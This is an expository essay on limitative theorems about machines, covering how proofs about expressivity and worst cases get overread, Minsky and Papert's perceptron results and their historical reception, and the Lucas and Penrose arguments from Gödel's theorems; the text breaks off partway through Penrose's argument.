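# Limitative theorems about learning machines and the conclusions drawn from them

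## What a limitative theorem proves and how it can be overread

A limitative theorem is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, no system in a stated class can do a stated thing. The best-known examples come from logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Since the 1960s, researchers have proved many such theorems about machines that learn from data, which include today's AI systems.

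People have used these theorems to argue that AI will never do certain things, and several of those arguments were wrong even though the mathematics was right. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, gathered several dozen such results and found that some were too specific to apply widely or rested on unstated assumptions.

Most limitative theorems have the form "for every machine in a class M, if assumptions A hold, the machine cannot do task T." A conclusion about an actual machine also requires the premises that the machine belongs to M, that A holds for the way people use it, and that T is the task they cared about. A premise that the conclusion needs but the theorem does not supply is an inferential gap, which a measurement or a second proof can sometimes fill. Overreading a correct theorem means drawing a conclusion that its statement does not support, usually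 by ignoring such a gap.

An 8-bit counter shows how a limitative theorem can be overread. It stores a number in eight binary digits, so it has 2^8 = 256 possible states and can represent the numbers 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returns it to 0. The theorem is that no 8-bit counter can keep an exact count past 255, because counting from 0 to 256 requires 257 different states. This does not imply that computers cannot count past 255, because a computer is not a single 8-bit counter. If a second 8-bit counter advances each time the first returns to 0, the pair can count to 65,535, even though the theorem still holds for each one. The limit also depends on the task, since one bit is enough to track whether the number of events is odd or even, however many events there are.

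The missing premise is obvious here because everyone knows that computers have more than eight bits, but in research a missing premise can go unnoticed for years. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) describes an example from particle physics. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five listed conditions, that the symmetries of space and time combine with the internal symmetries of particles only trivially, each leaving the other untouched. Attempts to combine them largely stopped. Within seven years, three groups with other aims had combined them nontrivially, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. None of the groups' first papers mentioned the theorem. The proof had relied on an unlisted assumption, that a structure called a Lie algebra represents the symmetries, and the new work used a more general structure.

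Dardashti concludes that a no-go theorem in physics shows a contradiction between a goal and a set of assumptions, and that the proof alone does not settle which of them to give up. This applies only partly to AI. A theorem about 8-bit counters leaves no such choice when it is applied to 8-bit counters. The difficulty arises when someone applies a theorem about a mathematically defined machine to one that engineers have built.

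### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a function made of many small units. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero, so the unit outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Designers fix how the units are connected, which is called the architecture, and each setting of the weights then gives one function. Large networks have billions of weights. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of all functions it could output. For a neural network, these are the functions given by all possible settings of the weights.

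Training is the search for good weights. The developers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

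A language model is a network trained to predict text, which it handles in tokens (words or pieces of words). It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Most current language models are transformers, networks in which each position in the text draws on information from other positions through an operation called attention. Because each new token becomes part of the input, a model can write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and draw on it when it answers. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), a survey of theorems about transformers, reports that allowing such steps vastly increases what the model can compute. A theorem about a transformer that must answer at once therefore does not necessarily apply to one that can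 write intermediate text first.

### Expressing, learning and generalizing

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out that a trained network can fail at a task for different reasons. Expressivity fails when no setting of the weights computes the right function. Learnability fails when such a setting exists but the training procedure, such as gradient descent, doesn't find it with feasible amounts of data and computation. Generalization fails when the trained model fits its training examples but does badly on other data.

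Generalization is puzzling because many networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than training examples, and so could in principle memorize the examples and learn nothing else. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) lists why they don't overfit among the basic questions about deep learning. Theorists do prove bounds on the error to expect on new data, but a bound can be vacuous. For example, a bound of 300 percent on the error rate holds for any model, because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent.

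If no setting of the weights computes a function, no training procedure can find one that does, so Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability. The converse fails, as shown by parity, the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity if each position may attend to only one position at a time. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a two-layer transformer that computes parity using the usual attention, which averages over many positions. The results do not conflict, because they concern different classes M.

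Yet transformers trained on parity failed to learn it even for strings of 2 to 50 digits, according to Strobl and colleagues. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) offers an explanation. Flipping any single digit of any string changes its parity. The paper proves that, on long enough inputs, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely has many strings on which no single flip changes its output, and derives from this that parity is unlearnable at such lengths. The failure therefore reflects a limit on learning, and anyone who had cited Hahn's proof as its cause would have been mistaken.

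Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted well-known arguments that language models are inherently limited by whether they imply that human-level language is uncomputable, impractical to compute, unlearnable from feasible data, or beyond what the models can represent. A remaining class holds that language is not a computational process at all. Surprisingly many of the arguments came down to learnability, including some that sounded like stronger claims. The theorems, however, are mostly about expressivity. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, note that theorists have worked a great deal on which tasks lie in the transformer's hypothesis class and little on whether training can find the solutions. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes the literature in the same way. A sceptic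 looking for a proof will therefore tend to find one about expressivity, even when the argument needs one about something else.

### Bounds, costs and worst cases

The word "bound" causes confusion because whether an upper or a lower bound expresses a limitation depends on what is being measured. In work on expressivity, a lower bound is something a class of machines can do, and an upper bound is something it cannot do. In work on cost, the lower bound is the limitative result, since it proves that a task takes at least a certain number of steps or layers. An upper bound on cost is usually proved by giving a method that stays within it.

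Turing's theorem is about what no program can compute, however long it runs. Computational complexity theory studies the resources a computation needs, such as time, and above all how they grow with the size n of the problem. Growth like n² is polynomial and growth like 2ⁿ is exponential. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which is too many steps to be practical. Theorists treat polynomial time as feasible and exponential time as infeasible. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that this is rough, since a polynomial-time algorithm taking n^10000 steps would be useless, but says it has usually worked in practice.

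P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, as with a Sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though nearly all complexity theorists assume they do. Many limitative theorems are conditional on that assumption or a stronger one.

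Most of these theorems are also worst-case results. They concern the hardest instance or distribution allowed, which may be very different from those found in practice. In *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, Roughgarden (2018) gives the simplex method as the most famous example of this gap. George Dantzig invented the method in the 1940s to optimize under linear constraints, such as limited supplies, and it routinely solves problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it takes exponential time. Worst-case analysis alone would therefore favor the ellipsoid method, the first method for these problems guaranteed to run in polynomial time, even though it is much slower in practice.

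A good explanation took decades to find. In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that a little randomness in the problem makes the running time polynomial, though their bound included a term raised to the 30th power. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025), Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts have now lowered the bound substantially and proved that this approach cannot lower it further. Klee and Minty's theorem is still true, but the problems they constructed are not the ones that airlines and factories have to solve.

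Adding an assumption about the inputs can turn a negative result into a positive one. A computer keeps some pages of data in a small fast memory and must choose which to discard when it needs another. For every fixed rule for choosing, there is a sequence of requests in which the requested page is always missing from the fast memory. But real programs tend to reuse pages they used recently. Roughgarden describes a theorem that assumes any stretch of w requests involves at most about √w different pages. If the fast memory holds 10,000 pages and the computer always discards the least recently used one, the requested page is then missing at most 1 percent of the time.

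Training neural networks is another example. Minimizing a function with many hills and valleys is NP-hard in general, and classical theory guarantees only that gradient descent reaches a point where the slope is close to zero, where the function's value may still be high. In practice, as *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes, simple versions of gradient descent reliably find good parameters for very large networks. Theorists are still working out why.

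Worst-case theorems are most relevant where an opponent picks the input. Roughgarden exempts cryptography from his complaint about worst-case analysis for this reason, and Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly describe AI safety as a search for guarantees against an ideal adversary.

Many theorems are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as the input size n grows without limit, so by themselves they imply nothing about n = 10,000. Every counter of fixed size eventually overflows, for example, but a 64-bit counter receiving a billion events a second takes more than 580 years to do so. Theorists still use asymptotic statements because once input length is capped, only finitely many inputs remain, a big enough lookup table handles them all, and the differences between kinds of machine that the theorems were meant to capture disappear. Strobl and colleagues add that some limits appear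 at modest lengths, and give parity as an example. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a more recent survey, still calls it a central challenge for the field to determine how far such results describe trained models.

### Dismissing a theorem that applies

Overreading a theorem is a mistake in inference and doesn't make the theorem false. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a theorem that does apply. For example, a turnstile that keeps its count in one 8-bit register will show 0 after the 256th visitor, and pointing out that computers can count much higher doesn't refute this.

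Aaronson reviews the standard complaints about complexity theory, including that its results are asymptotic, that they concern worst cases and that many depend on unproved conjectures. He grants that these complaints have some merit but denies that they give anyone a "license to dismiss" a result they dislike. For instance, the worst-case objection is weaker than it sounds, because almost all complexity theorists believe that some NP problems are also hard on average, and modern cryptography depends on that hardness. Aaronson asks doubters to commit to a specific claim that could turn out false. Someone who thinks that quantum computers will never beat ordinary ones at anything useful can hold that quantum mechanics is wrong, that fast ordinary algorithms exist but nobody has found them, or that the overheads will cancel the gains. Likewise, anyone who sets aside a theorem about learning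 machines should be able to name the premise that fails.

### How the cases were chosen

In each of the main cases, people took a correct theorem and drew from it a conclusion about what machines or minds can do. Later experience or criticism has made it possible to locate the gap between the theorem and the conclusion. The gap often comes from a familiar mistake, such as taking the worst case for the usual case or a part for the whole system. The conclusions date from the 1960s to 2026, though some of the theorems are older.

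Cases chosen because an inference went wrong cannot show how often such inferences go wrong. The comparison therefore also includes limitative results whose predictions held up in practice. Even together, these cases are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often limitative arguments fail in general.

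## Perceptrons: the 1969 limits on single-layer networks

The earliest of the main cases concerns the perceptron, a pattern-recognizing machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert estimated that perhaps a hundred groups were soon experimenting with it. They also proved theorems about such machines, many of which describe what the machines cannot do. The theorems are correct, but the main ones concern machines with only one layer of adjustable weights, so they do not support the conclusion many people drew, that neural networks in general were a dead end.

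### A weighted vote over fixed predicates

Minsky and Papert treat a picture as a set X of black squares on a grid, which they call the retina. A predicate is a property that a picture either has or lacks, such as being convex, and it takes the value 1 or 0. A perceptron starts from a fixed collection of simple "partial predicates" φ₁, …, φₙ. It gives each one a weight and answers yes when

α₁φ₁(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ.

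Training changes the weights α and the threshold θ, but never the partial predicates themselves.

A perceptron with unrestricted partial predicates could compute any property, since one of the predicates could be the property itself. Minsky and Papert therefore studied restricted families. In a diameter-limited perceptron, each partial predicate depends only on squares within a region of fixed diameter. In an order-limited perceptron, each depends on at most k squares, which may lie anywhere. The order of a property is the smallest k for which some choice of partial predicates and weights computes it. A perceptron can therefore decide whether a low-order property holds by adding up evidence from a few squares at a time.

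Convexity has order at most 3. A figure is convex if no two of its points have a midpoint outside it, and checking two points and their midpoint involves three squares. In an earlier paper, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), Minsky and Papert worked out the order of several other properties.

| Property of the picture | Order |
|---|---|
| At least M black squares | 1 |
| Exactly M black squares | 2 |
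| A single solid convex figure | at most 3 |
| The outline of a complete circle | at most 4 |
| An odd number of black squares (parity) | the number of squares on the grid |
| All black squares connected | grows without limit as the grid grows |

Researchers already knew that Rosenblatt's training procedure would eventually find suitable weights if any existed. Minsky and Papert could find nothing in the large perceptron literature about which properties had suitable weights, so their main theorems address this question of expressivity.

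### XOR

The smallest example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that a single unit computes it by testing whether w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. The four possible inputs impose four conditions:

- (0, 0) must give no, so 0 ≤ θ.
- (1, 0) must give yes, so w₁ > θ.
- (0, 1) must give yes, so w₂ > θ.
- (1, 1) must give no, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition.

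A network can compute exclusive-or if it has one extra unit, called a hidden unit, between input and output. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes the smallest such network. The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit receives each input with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2, and its threshold is 0.5. Its total is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for (1, 1), so it turns on only when exactly one input is 1.

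A common summary of the book, that perceptrons cannot compute XOR, is true if the partial predicates are just the two inputs. But the definition also allows a partial predicate that depends on both squares, such as the product x₁x₂. A perceptron can then compute XOR by testing whether x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0, which is why Minsky and Papert list XOR as having order 2. The hidden unit computes the same product. XOR is parity on two squares, and parity becomes harder for perceptrons as the grid grows.

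### Connectedness

Four figures are enough to prove that no diameter-limited perceptron can tell whether a figure is connected. Each has three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is. If one goes up and the other down, the figure is connected. The bars are several times longer than the permitted diameter, so no partial predicate depends on both ends.

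Let S be the total score when both links are up. The figure is then disconnected, so S ≤ θ. Moving only the left link down affects only the partial predicates near the left end and changes the score by some amount a. The new figure is connected, so S + a > θ, which means a is positive. Moving only the right link down changes the score by b, which is positive for the same reason. When both links move down, each end changes exactly as it did before, so the score is S + a + b. Since b is positive and S + a is already above θ, this score is also above θ, and the perceptron classifies the figure as connected, although its top bar is separate. This is the same argument as for XOR, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

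Even when each partial predicate can draw on scattered squares, recognizing connectedness on a bigger grid requires partial predicates that depend on more squares. To show this, Minsky and Papert take a grid with 2m + 1 rows of 4m² squares and color every odd-numbered row black. The picture is then connected exactly when each of the m other rows contains at least one black square. They had already proved that this condition has order m, which grows with the grid. On a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges join, some partial predicates must depend on many hundreds of squares.

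An ordinary computer can check connectedness without difficulty. The same paper gives a procedure that does so by tracing the boundaries in a picture, with a working memory of little more than 2 log₂|R| symbols, where |R| is the number of squares. For a million squares, that is about 40 symbols. The limit comes from adding up independent pieces of evidence all at once, so it never applied to computers in general.

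### Parity

The parity theorem is that at least one partial predicate must depend on every square of the grid. Suppose instead that each depends on at most k squares. These predicates can be rewritten in terms of masks, where a mask equals 1 if every square in a chosen set is black and 0 otherwise. For example, "square 1 is black and square 2 is white" equals x₁ − x₁x₂, the mask for square 1 minus the mask for squares 1 and 2. Any partial predicate on at most k squares is a weighted sum of masks of at most k squares, so the perceptron's score is too.

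The next step is to average the weights. Parity depends only on how many squares are black, so shuffling the squares does not affect it. If one set of weights computes parity, so does the set produced by any shuffle. The average over all shuffles also computes parity, because the average of scores above the threshold is above the threshold, and likewise for scores below. After averaging, all masks with j squares have the same weight βⱼ.

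A picture with n black squares satisfies n(n − 1)…(n − j + 1)/j! of the masks with j squares. The total score is therefore a polynomial in n:

P(n) = β₀ + β₁n + β₂n(n − 1)/2 + …,

whose degree is at most k. To compute parity, P must be at or below the threshold at n = 0, above it at 1, back down at 2, and so on up to |R|. That takes |R| crossings, and a polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times. So k is at least |R|.

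According to Olazaran, Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had 400 input squares and 512 partial predicates, each connected to at most 40 squares. No setting of its weights could have computed the parity of all 400 squares. The course text *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* notes that the theorem holds even if each partial predicate can be any function of its squares, and Rosenblatt's were simpler.

Theorists of computation admire this work. In his obituary post *Marvin Minsky*, Aaronson singles out how the proofs turn questions about computation into questions about low-degree polynomials. *Minsky The Theorist* (2016) describes the book as the first strong set of lower bounds for a large class of circuits, more than a decade ahead of its time.

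### The size of the weights and the time to learn

If a builder supplies every possible mask, suitable weights for parity do exist. One choice is 1 for each single square, −2 for each pair, 4 for each triple and so on, doubling and changing sign each time. A picture with three black squares then scores 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, and one with two scores 2 − 2 = 0. With any choice of weights, if odd pictures must score at least 1 and even ones at most 0, the average weight on masks of M squares must be at least 2^(M−1) in size. With 100 squares, the weight on the largest mask is at least 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Minsky and Papert point out that storing the weights would take more room than storing a list of all the pictures the machine is supposed to recognize.

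Combining two easy properties can also produce a hard one. "Region A has more black squares than region C" has order 1, and so does "region B has more black squares than region C." But the order of their conjunction grows without limit as the regions grow.

Minsky and Papert were also unimpressed by the guarantee that training would eventually succeed, because a real perceptron has finitely many settings and trying them all would eventually succeed too. They asked how training compares with such an exhaustive search, and showed that for some geometric problems the training time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the grid. This limit on learnability again applied only to perceptrons.

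### What they said about more layers

The 1967 paper also discusses a machine due to the physicist Augusto Gamba, in which the partial predicates are themselves threshold units connected to the whole retina. Today it would be called a two-layer network. It can easily compute parity. The first hidden unit turns on when at least one square is black, the second when at least two are, and so on, and the output weights alternate between 1 and −1. With n black squares, the first n units are on, and the total 1 − 1 + 1 − … is 1 if n is odd and 0 if it is even. This takes one hidden unit per square and no weight larger than 1. It doesn't contradict the parity theorem, since every hidden unit depends on every square.

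Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers add expressive power. In the last chapter of the book, they wrote that one could build a universal computer entirely out of threshold units. But they doubted whether anything useful about the perceptron, in particular its learning theorem, would carry over to multilayer networks. In section 13.2 they gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said it would be worthwhile to research whether this was right. They added that somebody might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayered machines, or a deep reason why there was none.

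Minsky and Papert labelled this a conjecture, and no theorem in the book supports it. They stated it less carefully in a 1971 report from MIT's Project MAC to the agencies that paid for research. They wrote that virtually nothing was known about Gamba's machines, but that they believed these could do little more than a low-order perceptron. Parity already showed that this was false in general.

O'Toole's *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile* (2026) calls the judgment the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. It was wrong, but it was not unusual in 1969. Nils Nilsson, who worked on neural networks at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), wrote in 1965 that nobody had an efficient rule for adjusting all the layers of a network (quoted in Olazaran). Charles Rosen, who led the SRI group, later said that the group never solved the problem and that everybody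 was aware of the problem.

The inference from the book to neural networks in general therefore relied on two unsupported premises. One was that extra layers would not let a network compute more, which was known to be false. The other was that nobody would find a practical way to train them, which was an open question.

### Whether the book caused the decline

Research on neural networks shrank in the late 1960s and stayed small through the 1970s. Many people have blamed Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*. In a 1981 profile that Olazaran quotes, Minsky himself said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout this period, complained that Minsky and Papert drew conclusions about the whole field from a single line of research and actively promoted them. Robert Hecht-Nielsen,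 an engineer and neural-network entrepreneur, went further in his textbook *Neurocomputing* and described a campaign to discredit the field and divert its funding.

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three main groups had already left neural network research before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969, so the book can't have caused them to leave. Bernard Widrow's group had moved to adaptive signal processing for uses such as antennas and telephone systems, where it was doing well. The SRI group ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966. It then hired a former student of Minsky's, who taught its members the programming language LISP, and went on to build a robot called Shakey.

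Rosenblatt carried on with little money. The Office of Naval Research, his main backer, typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to give, whereas the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could spend millions. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out. American science funding had also grown more slowly since about 1965, and the military increasingly wanted applications. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

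Many of the book's arguments, however, were well known by the mid-1960s, so they could have helped to drive people away before the book was published. Olazaran thinks they did, and he calls the book the last push in a decline that was already under way. This is the better-supported account, since it explains the early departures and still leaves the book some influence.

The theorems did not persuade the researchers who had worked on neural networks. Widrow thought Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron "sufficiently narrowly so that they could prove that it couldn't do anything". David Block, a mathematician and colleague of Rosenblatt's, wrote in a 1970 review that perceptron researchers had regarded the simple machine as a temporary handhold, and that Minsky and Papert had mistaken it for the final structure. He added that people can't tell at a glance whether the number of dots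 in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, so a model of human perception need not do so either. Both men were right about the scope of the theorems, but neither had what the field needed, a good way to train the more complicated networks they preferred.

### Papert's account

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retells the affair as Snow White. Neural networks and symbolic AI, which works by programming explicit rules, are sisters. The symbolic sister wants to keep the Pentagon's money for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill the other. They come back with a proof that turns out to be the heart of a pig. Papert was parodying the story that neural network researchers were telling about him, so it would be a mistake to quote his version as a confession.

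Papert's own account is more mixed. He admits to some hostility, and says that he and Minsky thought money and effort were being wasted on misleading practical applications of neural networks. But he says their main aim was to find out which tasks suit which machines, and that more than half of the book is about things perceptrons surprisingly can do. He blames AI researchers' search for one universal mechanism of intelligence. Because they wanted to know whether neural networks were good or bad in general, he thinks it was "almost inevitable" that they would use the book as proof that the networks were universally bad.

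Olazaran is suspicious of this, because by 1988 neural networks were back and Papert had reason to distance himself from their earlier decline. The 1969 text partly supports Papert. In the introduction, Minsky and Papert deny that they oppose machines that learn and say that adjusting weights can work well when the partial predicates suit the task. Yet they also dismiss most of the writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value" and describe their project as a somewhat therapeutic attempt to dispel a misconception. These remarks gave readers some reason to think that the whole subject was finished. Not everyone drew that conclusion, though, and Michael Arbib wrote in 1969 that people were hailing the book as an exciting new chapter in the theory of pattern recognition.

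### Backpropagation

A method for training hidden units reopened the question. A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in one of its weights usually doesn't change the final answer, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Units whose output rises smoothly solve this problem. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart and colleagues made widely known in 1986, then calculates how much each weight in each layer contributes to the error.

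It works backward from the output. Let eⱼ be the rate at which the loss changes with the output of unit j. For the output units, this comes directly from comparing the answer with the desired one. For a hidden unit h that feeds later units with weights wⱼ, it is

eₕ = Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ eⱼ,

where sⱼ is the slope of unit j's curve at its current input. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight coming into h is then eₕ times sₕ times the signal on that connection. One pass forward and one pass backward give the slopes for all the weights in the network, and gradient descent does the rest.

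Rumelhart and colleagues tried this on XOR, among other problems. Papert reports that the network needed 2,232 training cycles, each consisting of one of the four possible inputs and feedback on whether the network's answer was correct. If all four inputs appeared equally often, each was presented 558 times. Papert asked whether it was more impressive that the network learned at all or that it learned so slowly, and he wanted a theory of tasks that would explain the number.

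Rumelhart and colleagues showed experimentally that backpropagation, a general procedure, could find weights for a hidden layer on a task that no single unit can do. They concluded that the old pessimism about multilayer learning was misplaced, although they lacked the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had thought might be needed. Backpropagation has no general guarantee of finding good weights, and parity on long inputs is still hard to learn by gradient descent, but researchers have made a great deal of progress without such a guarantee.

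### The 1988 epilogue and a later claim about layers

In an epilogue to the expanded 1988 edition, Minsky and Papert maintained that little of significance had changed since 1969. They expected gradient descent to work badly on large networks because it would get stuck in local minima (low points that are not the lowest), need enormous weights and converge too slowly. Papert summarized their worry the same year, saying that the new results were all on toy problems and that no theoretical analysis showed the performance would hold at larger scales.

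The observation about toy problems was accurate, but the forecast was wrong, since developers now train networks with billions of weights by variants of gradient descent. As with the "sterile" judgment, Minsky and Papert were extrapolating from small cases they knew extremely well, and their theorems about perceptrons gave the forecast little support. In *Foreword*, written for a reissue of the book, Bottou (2017) thinks readers should ask what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network research was still missing, rather than whether the book killed perceptron research. That is a good reason to read the book, although their record on forecasts about larger networks is poor.

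A blog comment posted some years later under Minsky's name correctly states that backpropagation refutes none of the theorems, because they are about whether suitable weights exist. The commenter also claims, while admitting that there is no decent proof, that even a multilayer network without loops cannot tell whether a picture contains one object or several unless it has about as many layers as the picture has squares. In the 2011 interview *The problem with perceptrons*, Minsky likewise called it a "false rumor" that neural network researchers had escaped the limits.

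The claim about layers is false. A first layer of threshold units can record which pairs of black squares are neighbors. Two squares are within two steps of each other if some third square is within one step of both, within four steps if some square is within two steps of both, and so on. Each doubling of the distance takes two layers, one to test every possible middle square and one to combine the results. On a grid of 10,000 squares, 14 doublings cover any possible path, so about 30 layers are enough to decide whether all the black squares are connected. The number of units grows roughly as the cube of the number of squares, which is far too many to be practical at this size but is not the exponential growth predicted in the comment. The 1969 theorems do not address whether gradient descent would find such weights.

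## Gödel's theorems and the argument that minds are not machines

Unlike Minsky and Papert's theorems, which covered one design of machine, Gödel's incompleteness theorems cover every program that lists the consequences of consistent axioms about arithmetic, so some people have taken them as a limit on computers in general. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas used them to argue that no machine can fully model a human mind, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended related arguments in books of 1989 and 1994. Gödel's theorems are correct, but these arguments also depend on the premise that people can know that whatever system would capture their own reasoning is consistent, and nobody has established that.

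### The two incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. "F proves a statement" means that a derivation of the statement exists in the system F. Gödel's theorems apply when F meets three conditions:

- F is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- F is effectively axiomatized, so a computer program could list its axioms.
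- F includes enough arithmetic, roughly the basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the first theorem in its modern form, which is that some statement in F's language can be neither proved nor disproved in F. The second theorem is that F cannot prove Con(F), the statement that F is consistent.

Each condition is necessary. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including all the true ones. The set of all true statements of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but no program can list it. Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms, which is possible because its language cannot express enough arithmetic.

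Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be about proofs. He then constructed a statement G that is true exactly when the formal system F does not prove G. If F did prove G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. But that amounts to proving the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

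This reasoning can be formalized within F itself, which proves the statement "if F is consistent, then G." *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen 1998) explains that formalizing that proof inside the system is the main step toward the second theorem. The only premise F lacks is its own consistency, Con(F). If F could prove Con(F), it would also prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

### Lucas's argument

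Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system F, and the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of F.
2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce F's Gödel statement G as true.
3. A human mind can see that G is true.
4. So this machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
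5. The same goes for any other machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel statement. A built-in procedure that adds Gödel statements forever doesn't help either, because the procedure is itself a finite rule, so the system it generates has a further Gödel statement.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, no machine can have all the cognitive abilities of a human. Lucas still expected machines to match or outdo people at any particular piece of intelligent behavior, and denied only that one machine could do all of it. He allowed that a very complicated system of valves and relays might answer its Gödel question correctly. In that case, he wrote, it would no longer be a machine "within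 the meaning of the act", and its builders would have created a mind. Narrowing the word "machine" in this way protects his conclusion but leaves open what people could build.

### Knowing that the system is consistent

The trouble is in premise 3. By following Gödel's proof, a person can see only that G is true if F is consistent, and F proves this conditional too. To assert G outright, the person has to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

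For some systems, knowing that they are consistent is extremely hard. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about a function closely connected with the prime numbers, is equivalent to the claim that a simple inequality, published by Jeffrey Lagarias in 2002, holds for every whole number. A computer can test the inequality one number at a time. Let R be ordinary arithmetic with that claim as an extra axiom. If the inequality fails for some number, a calculation will expose the failure, so R is inconsistent. If it never fails, all of R's axioms are true, so R is consistent. Knowing that R is consistent therefore requires knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Nobody knew this until November 2026, so before then no mathematician could have seen that R's Gödel statement was true.

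Turing had already answered an argument like Lucas's in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He accepted that any particular machine has limits, but objected that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has none. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas had a fair reply to this last point. He said that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and that a mechanical model of a mind must be one definite machine.

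Lucas also recognized the problem of consistency. "At best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are," he wrote, and he reported a suggestion of Putnam's that people are inconsistent machines. He replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them, and that people don't assert just anything, whereas an inconsistent system proves every statement. He also thought that we have to assume our own consistency for thought to be possible at all, and that informal arguments for it are legitimate even though a formal proof is unavailable.

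These are decent reasons for trusting human mathematics, but they don't establish Lucas's premise 3. They support the claim "my reasoning is consistent," but he needs the claim "F is consistent," where F is a particular program that might fill millions of pages. Someone who doesn't know that F describes their own reasoning could be confident of the first claim and have no opinion about the second. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), Paul Benacerraf concluded that such an argument could show at most that a person who is a machine of this kind cannot know which one.

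### Penrose's arguments

Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) tries to close this gap by appealing to the way mathematicians work:

1. Suppose mathematicians decide what is true by following some algorithm A.
2. Mathematics proceeds by steps that mathematicians can see to be valid, so they can see that A is sound, meaning that it endorses only truths.
3. If A is sound, its Gödel statement is true, and mathematicians can see this.
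4. But A cannot establish that statement.
5. So mathematicians are not following A.

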